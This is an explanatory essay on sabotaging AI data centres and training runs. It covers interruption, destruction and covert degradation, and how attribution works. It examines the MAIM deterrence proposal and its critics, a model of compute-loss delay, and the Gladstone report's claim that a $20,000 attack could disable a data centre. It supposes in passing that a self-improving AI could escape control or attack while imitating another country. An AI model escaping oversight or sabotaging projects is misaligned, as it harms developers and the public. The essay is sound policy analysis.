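# Sabotage of AI data centres and their power supply: attribution, cost and insiders

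## What sabotage of an AI project means and why it matters who did it

Sabotage of an AI project means deliberately damaging, disrupting or degrading it to make it fail or slow down. This includes a cyberattack on a data centre, arson against its electricity supply, a drone strike on its buildings or interference by a disloyal employee. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states could stop one another from seizing dominance through AI by threatening such attacks, an arrangement they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their argument depends on what they call the "relative ease" of sabotage. Most of the evidence for or against that claim comes from attacks on a uranium enrichment plant, electricity networks and commercial data centres, rather than on AI projects.

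### The parts of an AI compute project

An AI compute project is an effort to train or run advanced AI on very many specialised chips in one or more data centres. Its main activity is often a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or custom designs that do similar work. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, note that a training cluster can contain more than 100,000 chips. The chips sit in densely packed racks, in buildings that also hold cooling equipment, data storage, networking gear and usually backup generators.

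The research group Epoch AI treats several buildings as one AI data centre if they stand near each other, share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. The operator can divide such a site among many users and tasks, so an attack on one building may hit a training run, a bank's records or both.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle as the biggest site in November 2026. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that San Diego draws on average. The New Carlisle figure is an estimate of capacity, and the site may not always use all of it. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figure also excludes cooling. Epoch AI's standard allowance for a company like Amazon would bring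 the whole site to roughly 1,240 megawatts at peak.

An AI project also depends on people and suppliers, and even a modest project has many of both. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean training effort on 504 chips, a tiny number compared with New Carlisle. Five organisations, including the chip maker's local branch and a storage company, shared the monitoring of that cluster, and they had to combine their data to diagnose one slowdown that had not appeared in smaller tests. Staff also intervene in training runs often. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at the Chinese technology company deliberately stopped jobs 9,582 times in three months to change their code or data, which accounted for about 17 per cent of all recorded incidents.

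### Interruption, destruction and degradation

Sabotage can interrupt work, destroy equipment or quietly make the result worse. The losses differ so much that "disabling an AI project" means little unless we know which of these happened.

Interruption is the mildest form of sabotage, because large training runs often stop anyway. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in the 54 days it spent training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Developers regularly save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint. After a stop, the run resumes from the last checkpoint, and only the work done since then is lost.

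Engineers estimate that loss with a simple model. Let *T* be the time between copies, *M* the average time between failures and *δ* the time it takes to save a copy. Saving takes a share *δ/T* of the running time. A random failure wastes half an interval on average, so failures waste a share *T/(2M)*. In the main phase of the South Korean run, the team saved a copy every 2.23 hours, each save took about 18 seconds, and failures came about every 56 hours. The formula gives a combined loss of 2.2 per cent of running time, nearly all of it from failures. The team could have reduced the loss by saving more often, because the sum of the two terms is smallest when *T* equals √(2*δM*), here about 45 minutes.

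Lablup measured an average of 0.98 hours of lost work across 23 abnormal stops, which was close to the prediction. Resuming training took longer, with a median gap of 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when people did. Loading the saved model and data took about half an hour. The longest gap was 53 hours, because some failures came at night or on a weekend.

Much larger runs can do about as well. Wan and colleagues report that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97 per cent of the elapsed time on productive work, which leaves less than three days in ninety for stoppages of every kind. All these figures describe ordinary faults, whereas a saboteur can choose when to strike and can strike again. They do show that one brief interruption, whoever causes it, has little effect on a training run, so a claim of serious damage needs evidence of more than that.

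A saved copy of a training run cannot replace destroyed chips or buildings. If the developer has other chips, it can continue the run on them from the last copy, but it has less computing capacity. Otherwise, the project is delayed until the equipment is repaired or replaced. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. This is the closest figure to a replacement time, and it is a rough guide to rebuilding a whole campus in peacetime. Repairing part of a campus should take less time, and a shortage of parts could delay either.

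Degradation is the hardest effect to measure. The training run finishes, apparently normally, but the model is worse than it should have been. Hendrycks and colleagues place covert operations of this kind on a lower rung than physical damage, and compare them with Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iranian enrichment machines. Saved copies of the model help little while the fault goes unnoticed, because the developer has no reason to go back to one. In the worst case, the developer loses the whole run, plus whatever time passes before someone suspects sabotage. It is hard for either side to tell how much the operation achieved, because the model might have been disappointing without it.

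### Who did it, and how surely

Attribution is a judgement, made with some degree of confidence, about who carried out or ordered an attack. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), Herbert Lin makes the investigator's first task deciding whether there was an attack at all, since machines malfunction far more often for other reasons. This is difficult in AI training. Although nobody had attacked ByteDance's systems, more than 10 per cent of the incidents there gave no clear sign of their cause, and in one case engineers needed over eight hours of testing to find the faulty machines.

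Once an attack is known to be malicious, investigators can answer "who did it?" by naming a machine, a person or the party ultimately responsible, and being certain about the machine does not make them certain about the party. Lin illustrates this with an invented attack on a US defence computer in San Francisco. The attack is traced to a machine in Arkansas owned by an 84-year-old woman who knows nothing about it. The person who carried it out is a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about the San Francisco facility but never mentioned hacking. The same problem arises with physical attacks, where police may catch an arsonist without ever learning who paid him.

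Rid and Buchanan argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that "attribution is what states make of it", meaning that the quality of the answer depends on the skill, time and political attention a government gives it. They object to treating attribution as a technical puzzle that is either solvable or not. Intelligence services accordingly grade their conclusions. The US standard, as Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* explains, has one scale for how likely a statement is, from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly", and another for the analysts' confidence, which can be low, moderate or high. An agency can therefore call a state's involvement likely while admitting that its evidence is thin, and neither scale corresponds to proof in a courtroom.

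Governments also mean different things by the word. The Dutch government separated three of them in a letter to parliament in July 2019, which appears in CCDCOE's *National position of the Netherlands (2019)*, a page kept by a cyber defence centre in Tallinn:

- Technical attribution is the factual investigation into possible perpetrators, together with the degree of certainty it reaches.
- Political attribution is a government's decision to blame a particular actor, publicly or otherwise, without necessarily attaching legal consequences.
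- Legal attribution is a decision to hold a specific state responsible for breaking international law.

The letter concerns cyber operations, but its distinctions apply equally to a burnt cable or a wrecked building. Legal attribution is the most demanding kind. The acts of a state's own agencies always count as acts of that state. A state may also use a proxy, a person or group that acts for it while letting it deny the act. A proxy's acts count as the state's only if the state had "effective control" over the operation or adopted it afterwards. The Dutch government calls that threshold high and says that paying the group is not enough. The standard of proof rises with the seriousness of the accusation and of the planned response.

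The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which locked computers in British hospitals and elsewhere, shows that governments can make one form of attribution without another. Seven months later the United States publicly blamed North Korea. Britain said on the same day that "North Korean actors" were highly likely to be behind the attack. Writing as a legal adviser to the Dutch government in *Attribution for the purposes of State responsibility*, Theeuwen finds it difficult to say whether Britain's wording accused the state at all. None of the governments that publicly assigned blame took countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a victim may use to make a wrongdoer stop. A state needs legal attribution to take countermeasures, but not to expel diplomats, which it may do at any time.

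Outsiders can't learn much about the strength of a case from a public accusation. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that only some official statements mention evidence and few give a level of confidence, so a government may be more or less certain than it sounds.

### Punishment and denial

The attacker's identity matters most to a government that wants to prevent the next attack. Deterrence by punishment means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate against whoever carries it out. Deterrence by denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed or to matter. Michael Mazarr, quoted by the Atlantic Council, describes this as making an action "infeasible or unlikely to succeed".

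Lin argues that a victim who cannot say who is responsible for an attack cannot punish them, which makes future attacks difficult to deter. He adds that attackers cannot be confident of staying hidden. They do not know what the victim's intelligence services can see, or what a captured accomplice will say. A threat to punish can therefore have some effect even where identification is doubtful, though presumably less than a threat against a known enemy.

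Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, concludes that problems of attribution do not hinder deterrence by denial, and says the same of two other restraints, the attacker's own dependence on the victim and the taboos that states observe. Saved copies are a form of denial because they reduce what an attacker gains from an interruption. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, add two practical advantages of denial. A state can display its defences in exercises, whereas its willingness to retaliate is harder to convey, and defences remain useful if deterrence fails. However, a defender has to pay for protection whether or not anyone attacks.

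### Two questions about deterrence

Arguments about sabotage and AI often confuse whether the threat of sabotage can deter an AI project with whether anything can deter the sabotage. In the MAIM proposal, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a state hold back on an ambitious AI project. A government that promises to retaliate for attacks on its data centres is instead trying to deter the saboteur.

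The threat of sabotage can restrain an AI project only if the project's sponsors know what would provoke an attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this kind of deterrence requires clear red lines that rivals can monitor, a credible ability to carry out the sabotage and the will to do it. The paper adds that the leading projects must be secure enough to keep their technology from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival states to watch and damage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that such deterrence works only if the key parties already believe in it, and that better chips and algorithms will probably make it temporary.

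A project's ability to recover well from sabotage discourages saboteurs, and so weakens any attempt to restrain the project by threatening sabotage. Secrecy can strengthen or weaken such a threat. A state that expects to escape blame has less to fear from retaliation, so its threat is more believable. But a developer who mistakes the attack for bad luck learns nothing about the state's red lines, and one who blames the wrong country may retaliate against it.

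### Three claims that past cases can test

The case for sabotage as a cheap and deniable instrument depends on three claims.

The first claim is that sabotage costs little relative to the damage it does. Testing this requires knowing both what the attacker spent and what the victim lost, which depends heavily on how long recovery took. A small final act does not make an operation cheap if it took an intelligence service years to prepare. The attacker's costs also include losses from any retaliation.

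Another claim is that those responsible for sabotage are hard to identify. This may be truer of the sponsor than of the person who carried out the attack, since investigators may name the culprit within days but never the sponsor. It also matters whether the doubt came from weak evidence or from a government's reluctance to accuse. If states attack data centres openly, anonymity is less essential to sabotage than this claim implies.

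The remaining claim is that insiders make defence harder. An insider is someone who uses authorised access to a project to harm it. Walls, guards and distance do little against someone who works inside, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a data centre buried deep underground would still face this risk. But an insider may be easier to find than a foreign hacker, because the employer has a limited pool of suspects and already knows their names. Identifying the insider would still leave open whether they acted for a state.

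## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They claim that states will sabotage any rival that tries on its own to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain.

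MAIM is partly a forecast of what frightened governments will do whatever anyone recommends, and partly advice on how to organise the threat so that it prevents a race instead of starting a war. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, that some responses to the proposal have confused the two.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for deterrence begins with the advantage that a lead in AI could give one state. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) imagine a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers. It could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even learn to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. They expect the lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and design their own successors. A lead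 of a few months at the start could become impossible to close by the end. Other states could not rely on promises. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use. A recursion might also produce a system that nobody controls, which would threaten the developer's allies as much as its enemies.

Large AI projects are also exposed to sabotage. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large to hide easily, and most AI companies have weak security against a capable foreign state. Protecting everything would take time and money that a company racing its competitors would rather spend on developing AI.

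If both premises hold, a government that starts a bid for dominance should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds, and therefore hold back. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to stop a project before it is finished rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme.

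In their April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney question the first premise. China was then only about six months behind the United States, and they thought it could probably steal any model it wanted. They also expected that nuclear states could protect enough of their arsenals to survive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small gap into a large one, and point out that the heads of leading AI companies say they are planning for this. That gives a government good reason to worry, but it doesn't prove that a decisive lead would follow.

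The critics also doubt that governments would recognise the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence and cyber agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. This makes it likely that states will have the means to sabotage AI projects, but it is weaker evidence that a leader would authorise an attack that might lead to war. Delaney also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods lead to superintelligence.

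### The escalation ladder

MAIM's escalation ladder has four broad rungs: covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that such a ranking gives the target a chance to back down before things get worse and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

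Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance. They also want AI companies to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and rivals to accept inspections. They advise states against hardening their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation, because under MAIM a project's vulnerability reassures its rivals.

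That advice may be difficult to follow, because companies have ordinary reasons to protect themselves against thieves and hackers. According to *Against racing to AGI*, better surveillance and security might make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving missile strikes as the only threat. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing another country, the choice that the ladder is meant to avoid.

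### Why sabotage might cost no more than stopping

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would work. A state loses its AI project whether it halts the project itself or another state sabotages it. If the two outcomes are equally bad for the state, the threat gives it no reason to stop.

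Suppose a state is deciding whether to continue an AI project under threat of sabotage. Let *G* be the value of completing the project, *p* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *L* the state's loss from the sabotage beyond the project itself. Ignoring the remaining cost of the work, continuing is better than stopping if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which means *p* must be below *G*/(*G* + *L*). When *L* is zero, this limit is 1, so the state should continue unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If completing the project is worth 100 and the extra loss is 25, the saboteurs need a more than 80 per cent chance of stopping the project to make continuing the worse choice. If completion is worth 1,000 and the extra loss is the same, they need almost 98 per cent.

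The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a tension in the proposal. If superintelligence is worth more, rivals have a stronger motive for sabotage, but the threat of sabotage is also less likely to deter anyone. Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks sabotage would probably only delay a project, and that delay is a weak threat against a state that hopes for permanent security or world domination. A threat strong enough to deter would have to include attacks on other things the state values. This would turn MAIM from deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which carries a greater risk of war.

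The RAND researchers' comparison is less convincing for the higher rungs of the ladder, because a physical attack may destroy chips and buildings that a state could have kept and used for ordinary AI services if it had stopped voluntarily. On the lowest rung, the threat is weaker than the researchers suggest, because a developer who restarts an interrupted training run from a saved copy loses very little.

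Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. It might choose less dangerous methods if its rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. It would also reveal its intentions by refusing inspections and ignoring warnings. These benefits are plausible but more modest than preventing the project. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe no state would, in practice, carry on regardless of the consequences once it expected such a response.

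Rehman and colleagues also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defence, because the coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance. Their answer works only if the project is a bid for dominance, and a foreign government would have to judge that from outside. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most governments regard training AI as legitimate and a missile attack on a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. However, governments accepted the logic of MAD only after they had seen the effects of nuclear weapons on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

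### Red lines and the speed of a recursion

A red line is an act that a state has said or hinted will bring a response. A nuclear launch is an unmistakable one. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI has no similarly clear red line, because a state can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at the recursion, when a huge fleet of AI systems builds the next generation of AI without human help. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. AI that writes software by itself, which states would presumably tolerate, may not be far from AI that produces a decisive weapon. If a recursion took days or weeks, a rival might not notice it in time. An earlier red line that covered every dangerous project would also cover a lot of ordinary work, because developers cannot reliably predict what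 their next model will be able to do, a model built to be good at programming may also be good at AI research, and a model's abilities can grow considerably after its main training is over.

On speed, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. Both sides rely on forecasts. If a recursion turns out to be too fast to disrupt, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections to support earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

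They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. Delaney adds that it is unclear what would get a Russian aircraft near NATO territory shot down, but the possibility still restrains Russia.

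These examples show that a vague threat can work, although rivals may have left the American grid alone for other reasons. Everyone already agrees that wrecking a power grid or entering another country's airspace is a hostile act, and the only uncertainty is how much the victim will tolerate. Under MAIM, by contrast, states would first have to agree that an AI project can be a hostile act.

Abecassis would avoid the problem by moving the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would put the threat into a treaty. Its draft text provides for "Protective Actions" against a state that develops superintelligence, with narrowly targeted military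 force as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. The drafters prefer explicit wording because they think it strengthens the deterrent and makes the threat harder to misuse.

### Observing a rival's progress

A red line is useful only if somebody can see when a rival crosses it. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments would often misjudge this. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but they can be a poor guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. A government that counted only chips would have missed that improvement.

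A government could also see a bid for superintelligence where there is none. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that such a bid is under way, when China is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. A false alarm like this could start a conflict. But missing a real bid could let a rival win, and fear of that makes false alarms more likely, because a government that expects an attack may strike first.

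Other features of AI development make observation harder. At least a dozen American companies and laboratories were building frontier models when Arnold wrote, and many of them spread their work over several sites. States also have good reason to hide or understate their progress. If a state responds with more espionage, its rival may treat the monitoring as theft, because a spy with enough access to measure the rival's progress can probably steal its secrets too.

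Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence, not MAIM. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) partly supports them, since it also expects a race to aggravate existing tensions, including the danger that a crisis over Taiwan could become a war. Still, a policy of preventive sabotage can turn a mistaken report into an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that frightened states will attack anyway, and that MAIM at least encourages the inspections that would correct such mistakes. Whether MAIM adds to the danger therefore depends on whether states would sabotage one another's AI projects without it. If they would not, encouraging them to prepare for sabotage creates a new risk.

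Abecassis argues that the plan for inspections is circular. States would use the threat of sabotage to demand access to a rival's projects, but they need that access to know when the threat is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on their own intelligence gathering at first and move to agreed verification later. This solves the problem only if espionage works well enough at the start, which Arnold doubts.

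### Retaliation and attribution

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear warning of an attack, clear attribution, and near certainty that the victim could strike back. They think MAIM has none of the seven to the same degree. Their point about attribution concerns attacks by advanced AI, which might imitate another country's methods or have no identifiable operator.

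Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard for judging MAIM. They argue that a state sabotages a project because it sees an imminent threat, not because someone has attacked it, so MAIM requires neither retaliation nor attribution.

They are right about how MAIM differs from MAD. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*, where *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage from the enemy's retaliation, and *I* is the outlay on the attack. With an outlay of 1 and damage of 100, the prize must exceed about 12 if the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, and 910 if it has a 10 per cent chance. Forces that can survive a first strike keep *π* low and so make attacking unattractive. According to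 the paper, a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no equivalent of these forces, because the winner would dominate the loser completely. If so, a state cannot wait until its rival has won and then retaliate, but has to act beforehand, as MAIM proposes.

However, the victim of sabotage can retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If Americans believe this, they have little reason to take a Chinese threat of sabotage seriously.

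The saboteur's chance of staying hidden matters here, so attribution does affect the scheme. But Hendrycks and Khoja make a narrower claim, that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody would ever learn who was responsible. This is correct for the basic calculation, because the limit *G*/(*G* + *L*) doesn't depend on who the attacker is. A developer who expects a 90 per cent chance of losing the project has the same reason to stop whether the saboteur would be China, Russia or someone unknown.

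The developer does have to connect the sabotage with its own behaviour. If a project has a 90 per cent chance of being stopped whether or not it crosses the red line, the threat gives the developer no reason to stay behind the line. The developer should be influenced by the extra risk that comes from crossing, and it cannot learn of that risk from attacks that it mistakes for bad luck.

The attacker's identity matters much more to the parts of MAIM that are supposed to prevent war. Hendrycks and Khoja want mild sabotage to communicate a state's growing discomfort and its willingness to go further. The target can respond sensibly only if it knows which state is responsible, because it cannot negotiate with an unknown party or offer it an inspection. It would also want an assurance that the sabotage will end if it complies, which an anonymous attacker cannot give.

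There could also be several suspects. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects because it cannot compete with them. If the United States blamed China for a Russian operation, it could begin escalating against the wrong country. A saboteur could reduce this risk by admitting responsibility privately while denying it in public, but it would then lose much of its protection from retaliation.

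MAIM can therefore work as a simple threat of loss without attribution, but a system of warnings and negotiated limits requires it. Most of what Hendrycks and Khoja say about stability concerns that system.

### Conditions for a stable standoff

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who also work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examine a wider version of the idea, which they call the "Threat of Sabotage" regime, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. It depends on red lines, credible threats and timing. A country's breakout time is how long it would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI, and its rivals must be able to detect and stop the attempt in less time than that. If detection takes four months and the response two, a breakout time of five months is too short.

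To improve these odds, states could detect violations sooner by allowing one another to monitor AI projects, much as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights. They could also lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as the naval powers destroyed ships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Even these measures might not be enough once AI systems can carry out AI research, because a country could then advance quickly with little hardware. Barnett and Scher suggest that states might have to delete such systems, but admit that verifying the deletion would be difficult.

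They also ask whether sabotage would keep working. Each side would strengthen its defences after an attack, and usable methods might eventually run out. Governments might be too slow to prepare, or unwilling to act in peacetime, since most historical sabotage took place during wars. The authors rate the risk of war under this regime as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. Even if China and the United States stopped fearing each other, companies could still rush to build dangerous systems for profit.

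With monitoring and smaller stocks of hardware, the regime starts to resemble an arms control treaty, as Barnett and Scher recognise. They would prefer an international agreement to halt dangerous development. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, similarly say that its simple forms need no treaty but its more stable forms include verification and enforcement, which makes the version that states could adopt alone the most dangerous one.

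Other proposals try to weaken the motive for sabotage instead of using the threat of it to deter AI projects. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances between rivals and greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. That would deter conflict by denial and protect technological progress, whereas MAIM needs AI projects to remain vulnerable.

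*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not threaten its adversaries' existence, even if its AI gave it the power to do so. Delaney doubts that a promise made now could bind a country that nobody could punish later. But *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that the promise might only have to keep adversaries' fear below the point at which they would choose preventive war.

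### How much delay lost computing capacity would cause

Abecassis's view that sabotage would delay an AI project but not end it rests partly on war games. In two series of tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both sides kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which sabotage of any kind stopped AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

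A quantitative model of attacks on American and Chinese computing capacity supports much the same conclusion. Its author estimates that even extensive destruction would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. The model covers only computing capacity, not the effects of corrupting a training run, killing researchers or imposing sanctions.

The model starts from a target, the amount of "effective compute" needed to train an AI of a given ability. Effective compute combines the quantity of hardware with the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If better algorithms halve the calculations needed for a task, the same chips count for twice as much. The modeller projects how national stocks of chips will grow, with China's share of the world total falling from about 14 per cent at first to 9 per cent by the time of the attack. The modeller also projects software progress, which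 is faster when researchers have more computing capacity for experiments. The modeller then removes part of a country's capacity and measures how much later that country reaches the target.

A country that loses between 50 and 90 per cent of its computing capacity once is delayed only a little, because its capacity is growing. As a simplified example, suppose a country has 100 units of capacity and would normally double its stock every year. If an attack destroys 90 units, the country still adds the 100 units it had planned for the next year and 200 the year after.

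| Time after the attack | Without the attack | With the attack | Delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediately | 100 | 10 | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

The delay in the last column is how far the country is behind its original schedule. It shrinks quickly because most of the capacity the country will have in three years is added after the attack. If the country also lost 90 per cent of everything it added later, the delay would stay at 3.3 years. The example leaves out software, but it shows why the model's results depend more on whether a country can replace its losses than on the size of the first loss.

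The model shows the same pattern. When a country loses its supply of new chips but keeps its existing capacity, the longest delay is nearly ten times as long as when it loses only existing capacity. The effect is largest years before superintelligence, when most of the necessary chips do not yet exist. This is also when the evidence of danger is weakest and an attack is hardest to justify. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years for attacks in the final year before superintelligence.

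The victim's response can change the result just as much. The modeller considers a government that takes nine-tenths of the country's surviving capacity and gives it to the leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all its capacity for research. Suppose this company had 20 of the country's 100 units before the attack. If the country loses half its capacity, the company ends up with 45 of the 50 surviving units, more than twice what it had before. In the model, this response nearly cancels the effect of a large one-time attack, and after a smaller one the company can end up better off.

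The true delay could be longer or shorter if the modeller's assumptions are wrong. The modeller assumes that the country keeps building at its planned rate, but investors and insurers might refuse to back new data centres that an enemy could destroy. The delay would then grow unless the government paid instead. The modeller also assumes that AI will speed up its own development. If software improved more slowly, a loss of hardware would matter for longer.

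A delay is valuable only if someone can use it, and the modeller suspects that the years gained would be poor ones for diplomacy or safety research, because the victim would move its projects into protected sites under military control and trust the attacker less. China relies on imported chips, so it would also damage its own supply by attacking the producers that serve the United States. The modeller thinks milder forms of pressure might still work as deterrence, but says that nobody knows how effective they would be.

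Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, which he counts as a meaningful delay. He gets this figure by multiplying three personal judgements. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with sabotage, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

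His own definitions imply a higher figure of 42 per cent, which is the chance that the first two steps both happen, because he counts the second step only if the attacks delay American development by six months. The 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down. The other 17 percentage points are cases in which China's sabotage causes a substantial delay but the United States carries on.

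## The Gladstone report on cheap disruption and Chinese components

MAIM depends on sabotage being easy. The best-known public estimate of how easy it might be comes from *America's Superintelligence Project*, which the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris published in April 2025. They claim that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion AI data centre out of action for more than six months. They also argue that China makes so many data centre parts that it could prolong such an outage by delivering replacements late.

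### Who wrote the report and what they saw

The Harris brothers founded Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. The State Department paid $250,000 for an earlier Gladstone report on catastrophic risks from AI (Krietzberg, 2024, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*). David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that the earlier report contained "a lot of hype" but also a lot of real threats.

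For the 2025 report, the brothers spent a year asking what a government-backed project to build superintelligence would need to succeed. They interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a data centre that housed AI hardware for one of the big cloud companies, with a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel who were there to judge its security.

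The Harris brothers take no position on whether the government should start such a project, and readers have disagreed about what they were recommending. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, host Nathan Labenz told them that their findings read to him like a warning. Jeremie Harris replied that others had asked why he and his brother were telling the government to go ahead.

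The public version runs to 62 pages, and rows of asterisks cover many passages. They hide the method of attack, the equipment it would damage and many of the proposed remedies. The brothers randomised the length of the rows so that nobody could work out the missing words from the spacing. They said that the full version had circulated inside the Trump White House, according to Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The White House did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

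### The $20,000 claim

The claim combines the judgements of two unnamed people. A special forces operator thought a strike could destroy a key component of the data centre for under $20,000, assuming the attacker already had the necessary parts. The data centre's head of security answered "A year? Six months at least" when asked how long it would take to get the site running again.

Harris and Harris summarise this as a $2 billion facility out of action for over six months "on a budget of $20-30k". They have not publicly explained why their upper figure is higher than the operator's. TIME gave the cost as $20,000 and the outage as six months to a year. In the podcast transcript, Edouard Harris describes attacks that would cost $30 and disable a $10 billion facility for about a year. The $30 is probably a slip for $30,000, but both brothers give the $10 billion figure, which is five times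 the value in their report.

A $2 billion data centre costs 100,000 times as much as a $20,000 attack and about 67,000 times as much as a $30,000 one. But the attack would destroy only part of the data centre, and the owner would get the rest back after the repair. The lost use is a fairer measure of the owner's loss. If the facility loses its value evenly over five years, six months of idleness wastes $200 million, which is 10,000 times the cost of the $20,000 attack. This leaves out the repair bill and lost customers.

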